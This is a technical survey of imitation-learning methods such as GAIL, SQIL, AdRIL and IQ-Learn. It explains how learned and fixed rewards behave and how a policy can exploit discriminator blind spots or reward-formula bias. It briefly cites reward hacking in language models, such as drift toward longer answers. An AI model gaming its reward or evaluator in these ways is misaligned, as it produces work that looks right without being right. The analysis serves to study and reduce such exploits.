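# Imitation Learning Without a Discriminator: Can Policies Still Exploit Fixed and Implicit Rewards?

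## How a policy exploits a learned discriminator

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from examples of another agent performing it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as acquiring a policy, a rule that maps each state of the world to an action, by observing one or more proficient agents, whom they call the expert. The expert may be a person driving a car or another program playing a game. The demonstrations are the recorded states the expert met and the actions it took in them. Imitation learning suits tasks such as driving and handling objects, where people can show good behaviour more easily than they can write a formula to score it.

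Much of imitation learning relies on a score derived from the demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, the score comes from a discriminator, a classifier network that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's while the policy trains. The more expert-like the discriminator rates the behaviour, the higher the policy's reward. A policy can get a high rating by imitating the expert well, but it can also exploit the discriminator by behaving in a way that is nothing like the expert but that the network happens to rate highly.

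### From cloning to matching occupancy

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, needs no score. It treats the demonstrations as labelled examples and trains the policy to output the expert's action in each recorded state. A small mistake carries the policy slightly off the expert's path, into states with fewer examples nearby, where another mistake is more likely. *Random Expert Distillation* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2019) describes how such errors compound until the policy fails outright. Cloning works well with plenty of data, but demonstrations are often scarce.

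Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error instead. At each step the policy observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a number called the reward, r(s, a), and moves to a new state. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the run, so a policy that strays from a good path loses reward until it returns. Most algorithms discount future rewards, so a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value, with γ a little below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

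The occupancy of a policy, d_π(s, a), measures how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted; d_E is the expert's occupancy. A policy's expected total reward is, up to a constant factor, the sum over all pairs of occupancy times reward. Each occupancy belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner can reproduce the expert by matching the distribution d_π to d_E.

The other quantity is the Q-function, or critic. Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and obeying the policy afterwards. Many algorithms add a bonus for entropy, the randomness of the policy's choices, so that the policy keeps exploring. With a weight λ on that bonus, the Q-function satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

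Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = E_π[Q(s, a) − λ log π(a|s)]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value V of the next state s′. For the best policy, V(s) equals λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where the sum is over actions. This is a smoothed version of the maximum, hence "soft". The equation for Q can also be solved for r when Q is known, and some methods without a discriminator rely on this.

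### How GAIL trains a policy

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and demonstrations do not contain one. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, filled the gap with an idea from image generation, where one network produces pictures and a second learns to tell them from real ones. Their algorithm, GAIL, repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
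2. Adjust the discriminator D so that its output moves towards 1 on the demonstrations and towards 0 on the new recordings.
3. Convert D's output into a reward for each recorded pair, and take one reinforcement-learning step that raises the policy's expected total.

The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the policy's goal as fooling the discriminator into classifying the policy's behaviour as the expert's. A policy that does this is imitating the expert only where the discriminator is right.

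Formally, GAIL seeks a policy that minimises, and a discriminator that maximises, the expression

E_E[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where E_E averages over the expert's behaviour, E_π averages over the policy's, and H(π) is the policy's entropy. The best possible discriminator follows from a line of calculus. A single pair contributes d_E log D + d_π log(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives d_E/D = d_π/(1 − D), and therefore

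D* = d_E / (d_E + d_π)

The optimal discriminator D* equals 0.5 where the expert and policy visit a state-action pair equally often, and 0.9 where the expert visits it nine times as often. Substituting D* into the objective gives, up to constants, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, which is zero only when they match. With unlimited data, a perfect classifier and no entropy bonus, GAIL's objective is therefore lowest when the policy's occupancy matches the expert's.

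Practitioners commonly turn D into a reward in one of two ways. With natural logarithms, the sizes are:

| Reward | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.69 | 2.30 | above zero, no ceiling |
| log D | −0.69 | −0.11 | below zero, no floor |

Both rewards rise with D, so both favour behaviour that looks more like the expert's. The first is positive and grows without limit as D approaches 1, reaching 4.6 at D = 0.99 and 6.9 at D = 0.999, while the second is negative. A method called AIRL uses their sum. At D* the sum equals log(d_E/d_π), which is positive where the policy visits a state-action pair less often than the expert does and negative where it visits more often.

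Papers differ on whether D near 1 means the expert or the policy, so their formulas can't be compared without checking the convention. Here it always means "looks like the expert". Ho and Ermon use the opposite convention, and their algorithm minimises a cost of log D, which becomes the reward −log(1 − D) in the notation used here. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, use the expert convention and warn of the difference in a footnote. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, print an objective in one convention and rewards in the other. Using both as printed would reward the policy for looking unlike the expert.

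GAIL worked well enough to start a family of methods. In the 2016 experiments, it almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance on the harder simulated-physics tasks. On the hardest task, controlling a humanoid body, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never passed 60% of expert performance. Cloning did better on Reacher, a simple arm task. GAIL often succeeds despite the faults described below, so any replacement has to be compared with these results.

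### Blind spots, moving targets and built-in bias

Adversarial imitation can go wrong because of errors in the discriminator, instability in training or biases in the reward formula. These problems have different causes, though discussions often conflate them, and fixing one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

A blind spot is a region of non-expert behaviour that the reward wrongly scores highly. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) trace blind spots to the discriminator's training data. The discriminator learns only to separate the expert's behaviour from the current policy's, rather than from all other behaviour, so its output is arbitrary for behaviour that neither has produced.

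Suppose an expert robot walks at 1.3 metres per second and an untrained policy shuffles at 0.2. A simple discriminator whose only input is speed might draw its boundary halfway, at 0.75, and rate anything faster as more expert-like. If the boundary is moderately steep, the expert's speed gets D = 0.9 and a reward, −log(1 − D), of 2.3. Running at 3 metres per second gets a reward of 9.0. The data contain no examples at that speed that would lower the score, so reinforcement learning will push the policy towards it.

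The same problem affects rewards that people supply. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, point out that human ratings cover a fraction of the possible states, and that agents exploit reward errors in the states nobody rated. They contrast this with the opposite failure in GAIL, where a discriminator relies on an irrelevant difference, such as the lighting in the expert's recordings. The policy then gets a low reward whatever it does, so it can neither exploit the reward nor learn from it.

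Instability comes from the reward changing while the policy learns from it. Diwan and colleagues isolated this effect in Adversarial Motion Priors, a descendant of GAIL that trains simulated bodies from motion recordings. They trained a walking humanoid for 2, 5 or 10 million samples, then stopped updating the policy but kept training the discriminator. The policy's rewards still varied widely, though less so at the later stopping points. In a related test, they retrained the discriminator against a paused policy. Within 75 iterations, it perfectly distinguished the policy's motions from the recordings, and its scores for the policy's motions dropped to zero, which left no direction for improvement.

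Some of the trouble comes from the objective. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) modelled GAIL's training as a system of differential equations and proved that it cannot settle at the intended endpoint, where the policy equals the expert and D = 0.5 everywhere. When D is the same everywhere, the reward is flat, so only the entropy bonus still acts on the policy, pushing it back towards randomness. Setting the bonus's weight, λ, to zero restores the equilibrium. Ho and Ermon had already done this on every task but Reacher, so the proof can explain only part of the instability seen in practice.

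A policy can exploit bias in the reward formula even when the discriminator is optimal. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a three-state world in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, where the episode ends. Suppose a policy instead goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. If we ignore discounting when computing occupancies, the optimal discriminator gives D = 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, which makes up half of the policy's moves and half of the expert's. It gives 2/3 for the final move and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. Under −log(1 − D), those moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. (The paper lists the first two as 0.3 and 0.477 because it uses base-10 logarithms.) At γ = 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 in total, compared with 1.78 for the expert's direct route.

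The discriminator is correct in this example, and training it further would not help. Even if the policy matched the expert exactly, so that D was 0.5 on both of the expert's moves, one detour would still give a total reward of 2.05, compared with 1.38 without it, provided the step back kept its reward of zero. The exploit arises because −log(1 − D) is never negative and the policy can collect no more reward once the episode ends. The reward log D has the opposite bias, since it is negative at every step and so favors ending the episode early. Orsini and colleagues concluded from such effects that some of adversarial imitation's apparent success came from the sign of the reward and not from imitation.

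The shape of the reward formula matters as well as its sign. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) looked at state-action pairs that the policy visits about seven times as often as the expert, a level they associate with near-random behaviour. GAIL's formula still gives a reward of 0.13 for each such visit, almost a fifth of the reward for a perfect match. They used a language model to search for better formulas and found one that gives about 0.002 for the same visits. With the rest of the training set-up unchanged, the new formula beat GAIL's on games outside the search. However, GAIL's did better with two of the five ways of regularising the discriminator.

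### Updating the discriminator both corrects and destabilises

Now that the robot in the earlier example has learned to run, its recordings contain a lot of movement at 3 metres per second, all labelled as the policy's. The next round of discriminator training will lower the score for that speed. Updating the reward in this way corrects errors that the policy has begun to exploit, because the exploit itself supplies the missing training data.

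Substituting D* into −log(1 − D) gives a reward of log(1 + d_E/d_π). If a pair accounts for 1% of the expert's behaviour, its reward is 2.40 when it accounts for 0.1% of the policy's behaviour, 0.69 at 1%, and 0.10 at 10%. The reward for a pair therefore falls as the policy produces it more often, and the reward for behaviour absent from the demonstrations should fall to zero once the discriminator has learned to recognise it.

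Recent work on other kinds of model supports this. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) found that a frozen discriminator rewarded a drift towards ever longer answers, and that refitting the discriminator suppressed it. *Cooper* (2025) and *CoRe* (2026) report comparable benefits from updating reward models in mathematical reasoning and video generation.

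In the robot example, the correction also introduces a new error. If the simple discriminator now trains only on the expert at 1.3 metres per second and the policy at 3, it will move its boundary to about 2.15 and rate everything slower as expert-like. With the same steepness as before, the reward for running falls from 9.0 to 0.03, but standing still now earns 8.6, more than the 3.4 for the expert's own pace. As the updates continue, the policy could swing between moving too fast and too slowly for a long time.

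More expressive discriminators and longer memories reduce the swinging. If a network can represent a band of acceptable speeds and still trains on recordings of the early shuffling, nothing in its training leads it to favour standing still. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stores past behaviour, clips extreme rewards, and updates the discriminator several times for each policy update. According to the paper, a single update lets the discriminator lag behind the policy, which makes the reward noisy and open to exploitation. CoRe uses five to ten discriminator updates per policy update.

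The discriminator should learn neither too fast nor too slowly. Orsini and colleagues, who trained more than 500,000 agents on control tasks, found that its best learning rate could be over a hundred times lower than the policy's. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) reports that a discriminator trained alongside a musical accompaniment policy penalised the policy's unrealistic shortcuts. The joint updates also made learning less stable, so the researchers put them on an adaptive schedule.

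Self-correction has limits even when training is stable. Retraining can fix a blind spot only after the policy has visited it, and only if the discriminator can represent the difference between the policy's behavior and the expert's. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cautions that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and still settle on a new, better-hidden exploit. Retraining also does not change the sign of a reward formula, as the three-state detour shows.

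### What to ask of a reward without a discriminator

Several methods try to match the expert without training a classifier against the policy. Some give constant rewards to demonstrated and undemonstrated steps, and others derive the reward from a Q-function or measure how far the policy's behaviour is from the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues instead train a scoring network once and then freeze it, which they present as a way to turn imitation back into ordinary reinforcement learning. If the reward never changes, the policy has a stable objective, but errors in the reward are never corrected, so the policy can keep exploiting one it finds early until training ends.

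A method makes that trade only if its reward no longer depends on the policy. Even when the labels are constant, the average reward for a state-action pair can change with how often the policy visits it. A reward derived from a Q-function changes whenever training changes the Q-function.

The score a method gives to behaviour absent from the demonstrations also matters, because that is where its blind spots are. Demonstrations cover only a small part of what a policy could do, and every method scores the rest by some rule, such as a zero, a distance from the demonstrations or a network's extrapolation.

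GAIL's discriminator retrains on the policy's own behaviour, which lowers the score of an exploit once the policy has found it. A method without this retraining needs another way to correct exploits, or a reward that a policy gains nothing by exploiting.

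## Constant rewards: SQIL

One way to do without a discriminator is to set the reward by hand. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019), short for soft Q imitation learning, gives every step in the demonstrations a reward of 1 and every step of the policy's own a reward of 0, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on the two together. Although these labels are fixed, the average reward that the critic learns from them changes, and under ideal conditions it equals the output of GAIL's best discriminator.

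### How SQIL trains a policy

SQIL is a small modification of soft Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the Q-function of the soft Bellman equation and picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The algorithm stores past steps in a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them. It can therefore learn from steps that some other agent took, including the expert. SQIL first stores the demonstrations with a reward of 1 on every step, and then repeats a short loop:

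1. Let the policy act, and store each new step with a reward of 0.
2. Draw a batch, half from the demonstrations and half from the policy's own steps.
3. Adjust the Q-function to reduce its squared soft Bellman error on the batch.

For a set of steps with label r, the squared soft Bellman error is the average of

[Q(s, a) − (r + γV(s′))]², where V(s′) = log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′))

The soft Bellman error measures how far the value of an action is from its reward label plus the discounted value of the next state. SQIL minimises this error on the demonstrations with r = 1, plus λ times the error on the policy's steps with r = 0. The default is λ = 1. (λ is not the weight of the entropy bonus, which SQIL fixes at 1.) For continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, Reddy and colleagues use the same labels in soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a separate policy network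 alongside the critic.

SQIL gives a reward of 1 to each demonstration step and 0 to each of the policy's own steps, so the policy learns from the demonstrations through the critic. Suppose the expert drives along a road indefinitely. With γ = 0.99 and the entropy bonus left out, each state on the road is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A step that takes the car from the grass back onto the road has a reward of 0, but its target value is 0.99 × 100 = 99. A state ten steps from the road is worth about 90, so the policy prefers the quickest way back. Behavioural cloning provides no such incentive, because it trains the policy only on states the expert visited.

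### Cloning with a penalty on rewards

Reddy and colleagues derived these arbitrary-looking labels from behavioural cloning. When the policy is proportional to exp(Q), the log-probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), and cloning maximises this quantity on the demonstrations. This objective does not depend on where an action leads, so the Q-function can take any value in states the expert never visited.

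Following earlier work by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, Reddy and colleagues added a penalty on the reward implied by the Q-function, x = Q(s, a) − γV(s′). The penalty encodes a sparsity prior, the assumption that most behaviour earns no reward. It applies to the policy's steps as well as the expert's, and because it depends on the next state, it takes the consequences of actions into account. The original penalty used the absolute value of x. Reddy and colleagues used x² instead to make the penalty smooth, though a squared penalty shrinks rewards without making most of them exactly zero.

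With a penalty weight c, the loss on one demonstrated step is

−[Q(s, a) − V(s)] + cx² = cx² − x + V(s) − γV(s′)

On demonstrated steps, the loss cx² − x equals c(x − 1/(2c))² up to a constant, so it pulls the implied reward x towards 1/(2c). The policy's steps have no cloning term, so the penalty pulls their implied reward towards 0. When c = 0.5, these targets are 1 and 0, the same rewards SQIL assigns to demonstrated steps and the policy's steps.

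The terms V(s) − γV(s′) remain. If γ = 1, they cancel along each demonstration except for the value of the first state, V(s₀), and the value of the last, which is zero because the episode has ended. SQIL drops V(s₀), which regularised cloning keeps in its loss. If γ is below 1, the terms cancel only partly, and every later state keeps a weight of 1 − γ. Over a demonstration of 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, those weights add up to about 10, compared with 1 for the first state. At ordinary discount factors, SQIL therefore leaves out considerably more than an initial-state term and is only approximately equivalent to regularised cloning.

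Suppose an expert at a fork in the road turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, and the episode then ends. Cloning reproduces those frequencies because its V(s₀) term rises with the value of either action, which makes the two compete. Without that term, the demonstrations set the value of both actions to 1. A policy trained on them alone would learn which actions the expert takes but not how often, so it would turn each way half the time.

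### The labels are constant but the reward moves

The policy's own steps bring some of the frequency information back. Once the policy has imitated a demonstrated state-action pair, that pair is in both datasets, with a label of 1 in one and 0 in the other. Let d_E be its share of the demonstrations, and let d_π here be its share of the replay buffer, which mixes the current policy's behaviour with that of its predecessors. The pair contributes

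d_E(x − 1)² + λd_π x²

to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the effective reward:

x = d_E / (d_E + λd_π)

At λ = 1, this is the formula for the optimal discriminator D*, with the replay buffer in place of the current policy. SQIL's critic acts as a classifier, although it isn't trained as one, because it fits one label to the expert's data and another to the policy's. The main difference from GAIL is that SQIL's effective reward is D itself, which cannot exceed 1, whereas GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is unbounded above.

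Suppose a pair has a density of 0.04 in the demonstrations and 0.01 in the buffer. Its effective reward is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. As the policy improves and the buffer density rises to 0.04, the reward falls to 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. The labels stay the same, but a larger share of the critic's training samples for that pair now have a reward of 0.

SQIL's reward is therefore an updated reward, and it corrects itself much as GAIL's does, because the steps of an exploit enter the buffer with a label of 0. The correction may lag when the buffer is large. In a buffer of a million steps, an exploit that began 50,000 steps ago makes up at most 5% of the data. But a large buffer also reduces swinging between errors, as it does for a discriminator.

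The same mechanism penalises correct imitation. Sampling the two datasets equally limits this penalty. If a critic drew steps at random from 10,000 demonstrated steps and a million of the policy's own, a policy that matched the expert perfectly would have an effective reward of only 1/101. With equal sampling it gets 1/(1 + λ), or 0.5 by default. The effective reward can fall below this where the policy visits a state-action pair more often than the expert does, although Reddy and colleagues describe it as the minimum for mimicking the expert. If the buffer density in the earlier example kept rising to 0.16, the reward would fall to 0.2.

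Lower rewards for overused behaviour can help. At the fork, if the whole buffer consists of left turns, turning left earns 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 and turning right earns 1, so the policy starts turning right again. At the expert's 80:20 split, both turns earn 0.5, so only the entropy bonus affects the choice, and it pushes the policy back towards an even split. The reward and the entropy bonus balance when the policy turns left about 57% of the time. With a negligible entropy bonus, the policy would settle at 80%. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that SQIL matches the expert's occupancy, and it does not match it in this small example with their default settings.

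### What a policy can still exploit

The weight λ determines which exploits SQIL corrects. The table gives the effective reward for correct imitation, which has a density of 0.04 in both datasets; for a pause that makes up 0.1% of the expert's behaviour but 20% of the policy's; and for behaviour the expert never shows.

| Behaviour | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct imitation | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
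| Overused pause | 0.005 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Never demonstrated, but in the buffer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering λ almost removes the penalty on correct imitation and still gives undemonstrated behaviour a reward of 0. It also turns the reward into a test of support, so the reward depends only on whether the expert ever did something. A policy could then pause indefinitely, if the environment allowed it, and collect nearly the full reward at every step. At λ = 1, pausing soon stops earning reward. No single value of λ both gives correct imitation a steady reward and stops the policy from overusing rare behaviour.

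The formula doesn't cover pairs that appear in neither dataset. They have no label, so their value depends only on how the network generalises. In the earlier robot example, the critic may assign a high value to running at 3 metres per second, as a discriminator might, until the policy tries it and the buffer fills with zero-reward examples.

Correcting an overestimated value can take longer than correcting a reward, so the zero label does not remove the error at once. When running at 3 metres per second leads to more running at that speed, the target for each step is 0 plus 0.99 times the value of the next state, which the critic also overestimates. Without the entropy bonus, each complete round of updates removes only 1% of the error, so halving it takes 69 rounds. A network that generalises well could correct the whole region sooner.

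Such errors can also reach the demonstrated steps. The value V(s′) in the target covers every action available in the next state, including untried ones. If the critic overestimates one of these, it also overestimates the demonstrated step that leads to it, until the policy tries the action and the buffer records a 0. SQIL's effective reward is never negative, so, like −log(1 − D), it gives the policy an incentive to prolong an episode.

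### The 2019 experiments

Reddy and colleagues tested whether a policy trained with SQIL would return to demonstrated states after starting outside them. In Car Racing, a driving game with image observations, they turned the car 90 degrees so that it started across the track, a position that appeared in none of the 20 demonstrations. SQIL scored an average of 375, compared with 480 for the expert. Its policy learned to make a tight turn through the grass, straighten up on the road and drive on. Behavioural cloning scored −45 and tended to drive straight ahead into the grass. GAIL scored −97.

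The comparison with cloning is more informative than the one with GAIL, because cloning had learned to drive. It scored 698 from the usual starting position, close to SQIL's 704, and failed only when the start moved. GAIL scored −66 even from the usual start, about the same as random driving. Both SQIL and GAIL used Q-learning here, which suggests that the learned reward caused GAIL's failure, and Reddy and colleagues suggest that its discriminator was hard to train on images. This is evidence that constant rewards are easier to use, but not that they are harder to exploit, since this GAIL policy never became good enough to reveal what it could exploit.

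An ablation on Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft, removed parts of SQIL in turn. The scores are the best success rates over 100 consecutive episodes during training:

| Version | Shifted start | Usual start |
|---|---|---|
| SQIL | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Without the policy's steps (λ = 0) | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Without future values (γ = 0) | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Steps from a random policy instead | 0.47 | 0.82 |
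| Regularised cloning, which keeps V(s₀) | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| GAIL | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Expert | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Every version does well from the usual start. From the shifted start, SQIL needs the policy's own steps. Random steps are a poor substitute, presumably because they seldom cover the states that the policy later visits. This fits the account of self-correction above, where the critic learns that an action is bad only after the policy has tried it. The result for γ = 0 shows that the critic must also take into account where actions lead. Regularised cloning did worse than SQIL, which Reddy and colleagues attribute to the penalty on V(s₀). That term may contribute something at a fork, but it did not help here.

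GAIL's score in the table comes from a version corrected for bias in how it treats episode endings. The uncorrected version scored 0.98 from the shifted start, ahead of SQIL, because its log D reward favours ending the episode, which landing happens to do.

These two experiments provide limited evidence about reward decay because Reddy and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for Car Racing and to one millionth for Lunar Lander. At these values, a policy that matched the expert would have kept an effective reward of at least 0.99, so the decay to 0.5 could not have happened. Even so, raising λ from zero to one millionth increased the Lunar Lander score from 0.12 to 0.89. This is plausible because undemonstrated behaviour is never labelled 1, so any positive weight on its label of 0 can eventually enforce that label.

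The remaining experiments used λ = 1. SQIL beat both cloning and the corrected GAIL on three Atari games, Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. It performed about as well as GAIL on Humanoid and HalfCheetah, two simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine. SQIL's MuJoCo scores come from its best stretch of ten consecutive training episodes, so they don't show any later decline. The MuJoCo scores for GAIL and cloning came from another group's published results.

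### Why performance can collapse after a good start

Reddy and colleagues found that reward decay did no harm if they stopped training once the squared soft Bellman error had converged to a minimum. Their supporting plots cover two random seeds. The stopping rule is practical because it does not require the true reward. However, a small Bellman error shows that the critic agrees with the reward labels, and does not guarantee that the policy still behaves like the expert.

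*Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020) tuned SQIL and other methods on simple control tasks, then trained each method's best configuration for twice as long as in the tuning runs to expose instability. SQIL's performance dropped at times, especially with continuous actions, and the problem was worse on MuJoCo. The study attributes the drops to expert-like steps that are labeled 0. It also argues that early stopping is hard to apply because someone who has only demonstrations cannot measure when true performance begins to fall. GAIL and its relative AIRL also had occasional drops.

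In an environment with few states, a reward of 0.5 per step for matching the expert should be harmless because everything else earns 0. Continuous tasks are harder because states almost never repeat exactly. The policy's near-perfect steps are very close to the expert's, so the network has to fit 0s and 1s to almost identical inputs. If it averages over nearby inputs, small deviations earn nearly as much as exact imitation, and the policy can drift.

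A discriminator's reward also becomes constant once the policy matches the expert, and *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) notes that a constant reward is useless for training a new policy. SQIL's 0.5 is the same kind of constant reward with a different value.

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection in an appendix to *IQ-Learn*. SQIL's reward for a step depends on which dataset the step came from, so the solution that training aims at shifts with each random batch. They conclude that SQIL has no unique point of convergence and can become numerically unstable near the end of training. A simple calculation supports the claim about instability. If a pair has an effective reward of x, its labels have variance x(1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.5. At λ = 1, a policy that matches the expert has an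 effective reward of 0.5, so the labels are noisiest when the policy is closest to matching the expert.

Their first conclusion is too strong if it concerns the average over many batches. The effective reward is a definite function of the two densities, and in the fork example the policy has a single resting point, though it differs from the expert's policy. Large batches and small learning rates reduce the noise around that point. Constant labels can also have a well-defined objective. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) showed that labels of 1 and −1 correspond to minimising a bounded statistical divergence.

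### AdRIL lowers the reward for past behaviour

In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) also saw SQIL collapse, using their own implementation, built with advice from SQIL's developers. They attributed the collapse to SQIL never updating its discriminator. That seems to contradict the moving reward derived above, but the two accounts make different assumptions about how often states repeat. If no state occurs twice, no step is labelled both 1 and 0, so the reward stays at 1 on the expert's data and 0 on the policy's. The effective reward then moves only to the extent that the critic treats similar steps as the same. Real tasks lie between these cases, so how much SQIL corrects itself depends on the critic.

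Their alternative, AdRIL, updates the reward explicitly, storing the policy's runs in rounds and recomputing the reward at the end of each round. A demonstrated step earns 1. After k rounds, a step from those rounds earns a negative reward proportional to 1/k, and anything else earns 0, including steps the policy has taken since the last update. In terms of densities, the reward is d_E − d_π, where d_π is again measured over the stored runs.

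For the pair with an expert density of 0.04, AdRIL's reward falls from 0.03 to 0 as the buffer density rises from 0.01 to 0.04. AdRIL differs more from SQIL in how it treats exploits. Suppose 10% of the behaviour in the buffer is something the expert never does. SQIL gives it a reward of 0, the same as untried behaviour. AdRIL gives it −0.1, which pushes the policy away from the exploit even when it has found nothing better.

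Swamy and colleagues compared the methods on HalfCheetah and Ant, two simulated bodies in the PyBullet physics engine, with five runs of each method. AdRIL beat GAIL on both and did not collapse as SQIL did. They attribute this to AdRIL's reward updates, and derive a performance guarantee for its family of methods that SQIL lacks. But AdRIL needed careful tuning, and they tried six intervals between reward updates and kept the most stable. They also sampled the expert's and the policy's data equally on Ant but not on HalfCheetah, because they found that equal sampling helps on some tasks and does considerable harm on others. Instead of choosing when to stop training, as with SQIL, AdRIL's users must choose how often to update the reward, much as GAIL's users choose how often to train the discriminator.

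### Other constant-label methods and recent use

Reddy and colleagues name two concurrent methods from 2019 that they also regard as using constant rewards. One is Random Expert Distillation, although its frozen network can give different states different scores. The other, from *Sample Efficient Imitation Learning for Continuous Control* (Sasaki, Yohira and Kawaguchi, 2019), estimates the value of actions from stored steps without learning a reward function. According to *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting*, it does this by writing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAIL also minimises, in terms of the policy's Q-function. Its results were competitive with GAIL's, and it needed far fewer interactions with the environment. The three methods' derivations have little in common, which Reddy and colleagues take as a sign that the idea is promising. These differences also mean that evidence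 about SQIL's stability does not automatically carry over to the other two.

Researchers still use SQIL, mostly as a baseline. *IL-SOAR* (2025) reimplemented it with SAC and the original labels of 1 and 0. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) lists it among the baselines for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. If the steps labeled 0 come from a fixed dataset, their density never changes, so the effective reward is fixed as well as the labels. A policy that found a blind spot in that reward would add no data to correct it.

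*Generalize and Guide* (2026), a study of learning from a handful of demonstrations, gave SQIL extra zeros. Each batch contained 50% demonstrations of the target task, 40% of the policy's own steps and 10% demonstrations of other tasks, also with a label of 0. If d_O is the density of a pair in the other tasks, the effective reward becomes

d_E / (d_E + 0.8d_π + 0.2d_O)

The extra data label some behaviour as wrong before the policy has tried it, which could close blind spots. The study's stated aim was better coverage of the environment early in training. However, the extra data also lower the reward for behaviour that the tasks share. A movement equally common in the target task and the others starts with a reward of 0.83 instead of 1, before the policy has performed it. SQIL often converged faster than the other methods, but the study attributes this to SAC, which needs less data than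 the algorithm used for the others, so the labels may not have contributed.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) builds on SQIL by using a causal graph, a map of which variables influence which, to choose the past observations that the policy and critic receive. It trains two versions that differ only in the critic's loss. One uses SQIL's binary labels, and the other uses the objective of IQ-Learn, which derives its reward from the Q-function. Better inputs may stop a policy from copying a misleading correlation, but the binary labels still produce the same effective reward for whatever inputs the critic receives.

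The language-model methods closest to SQIL keep its connection to cloning but not its constant rewards. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added a penalty based on the Bellman equation to ordinary likelihood training, much like the regularised cloning behind SQIL, and reported more varied output without a loss of task performance. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proved that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce expert text token by token, is equivalent to a reduced form of IQ-Learn's objective, and recovered a reward for each token from the trained model. When the 2024 method uses only a fixed set of expert texts, it lacks the model-generated text that SQIL would label 0 and use to learn self-correction.

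## Rewards implied by a Q-function: IQ-Learn and LS-IQ

IQ-Learn (inverse soft-Q learning) fits a Q-function directly to the demonstrations without reward labels, whereas SQIL gives the critic constant ones. Solving the soft Bellman equation for r then gives IQ-Learn's reward. Garg and colleagues presented the method in 2021 as a way to avoid adversarial training, but its reward still depends on the policy, and a common version learns a reward that is a rescaled discriminator output.

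### Replacing the reward and the policy with a Q-function

The derivation starts from a problem that includes GAIL's as a special case, which is to find a reward under which the expert does better than any other policy:

max over r, min over π: E_E[r(s, a)] − E_π[r(s, a)] − H(π) − ψ(r)

The reward tries to widen the gap between the expert's score and the policy's, while the policy tries to close it. The entropy H(π) has a weight of 1 unless stated otherwise, and ψ(r) is a penalty that limits the size of the rewards. Solving the problem directly would mean training a new policy for every candidate reward. Garg and colleagues avoid this in three steps:

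1. They replace the reward with a Q-function, using the inverse Bellman operator r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)]. For a given policy, each Q-function gives exactly one reward and each reward exactly one Q-function, so a search over Q-functions misses nothing.
2. They replace the policy's expected reward with the value of its starting state. The values of later states cancel along the policy's path, so the policy's total reward and entropy bonus together equal V(s₀).
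3. They replace the policy with a formula. For a given Q-function, the best policy is π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a))/Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), and V(s) is log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)).

Only the Q-function is left to find. It should maximise

E_E[φ(Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

where φ(x) = x − cx² if the penalty is c times the squared reward on the expert's steps. This objective is concave in Q, meaning that it has a single peak and no lesser peaks where training could get stuck. The proof needs φ to be increasing, which is true only for rewards below 1/(2c), but Garg and colleagues show that the solution always lies in that region.

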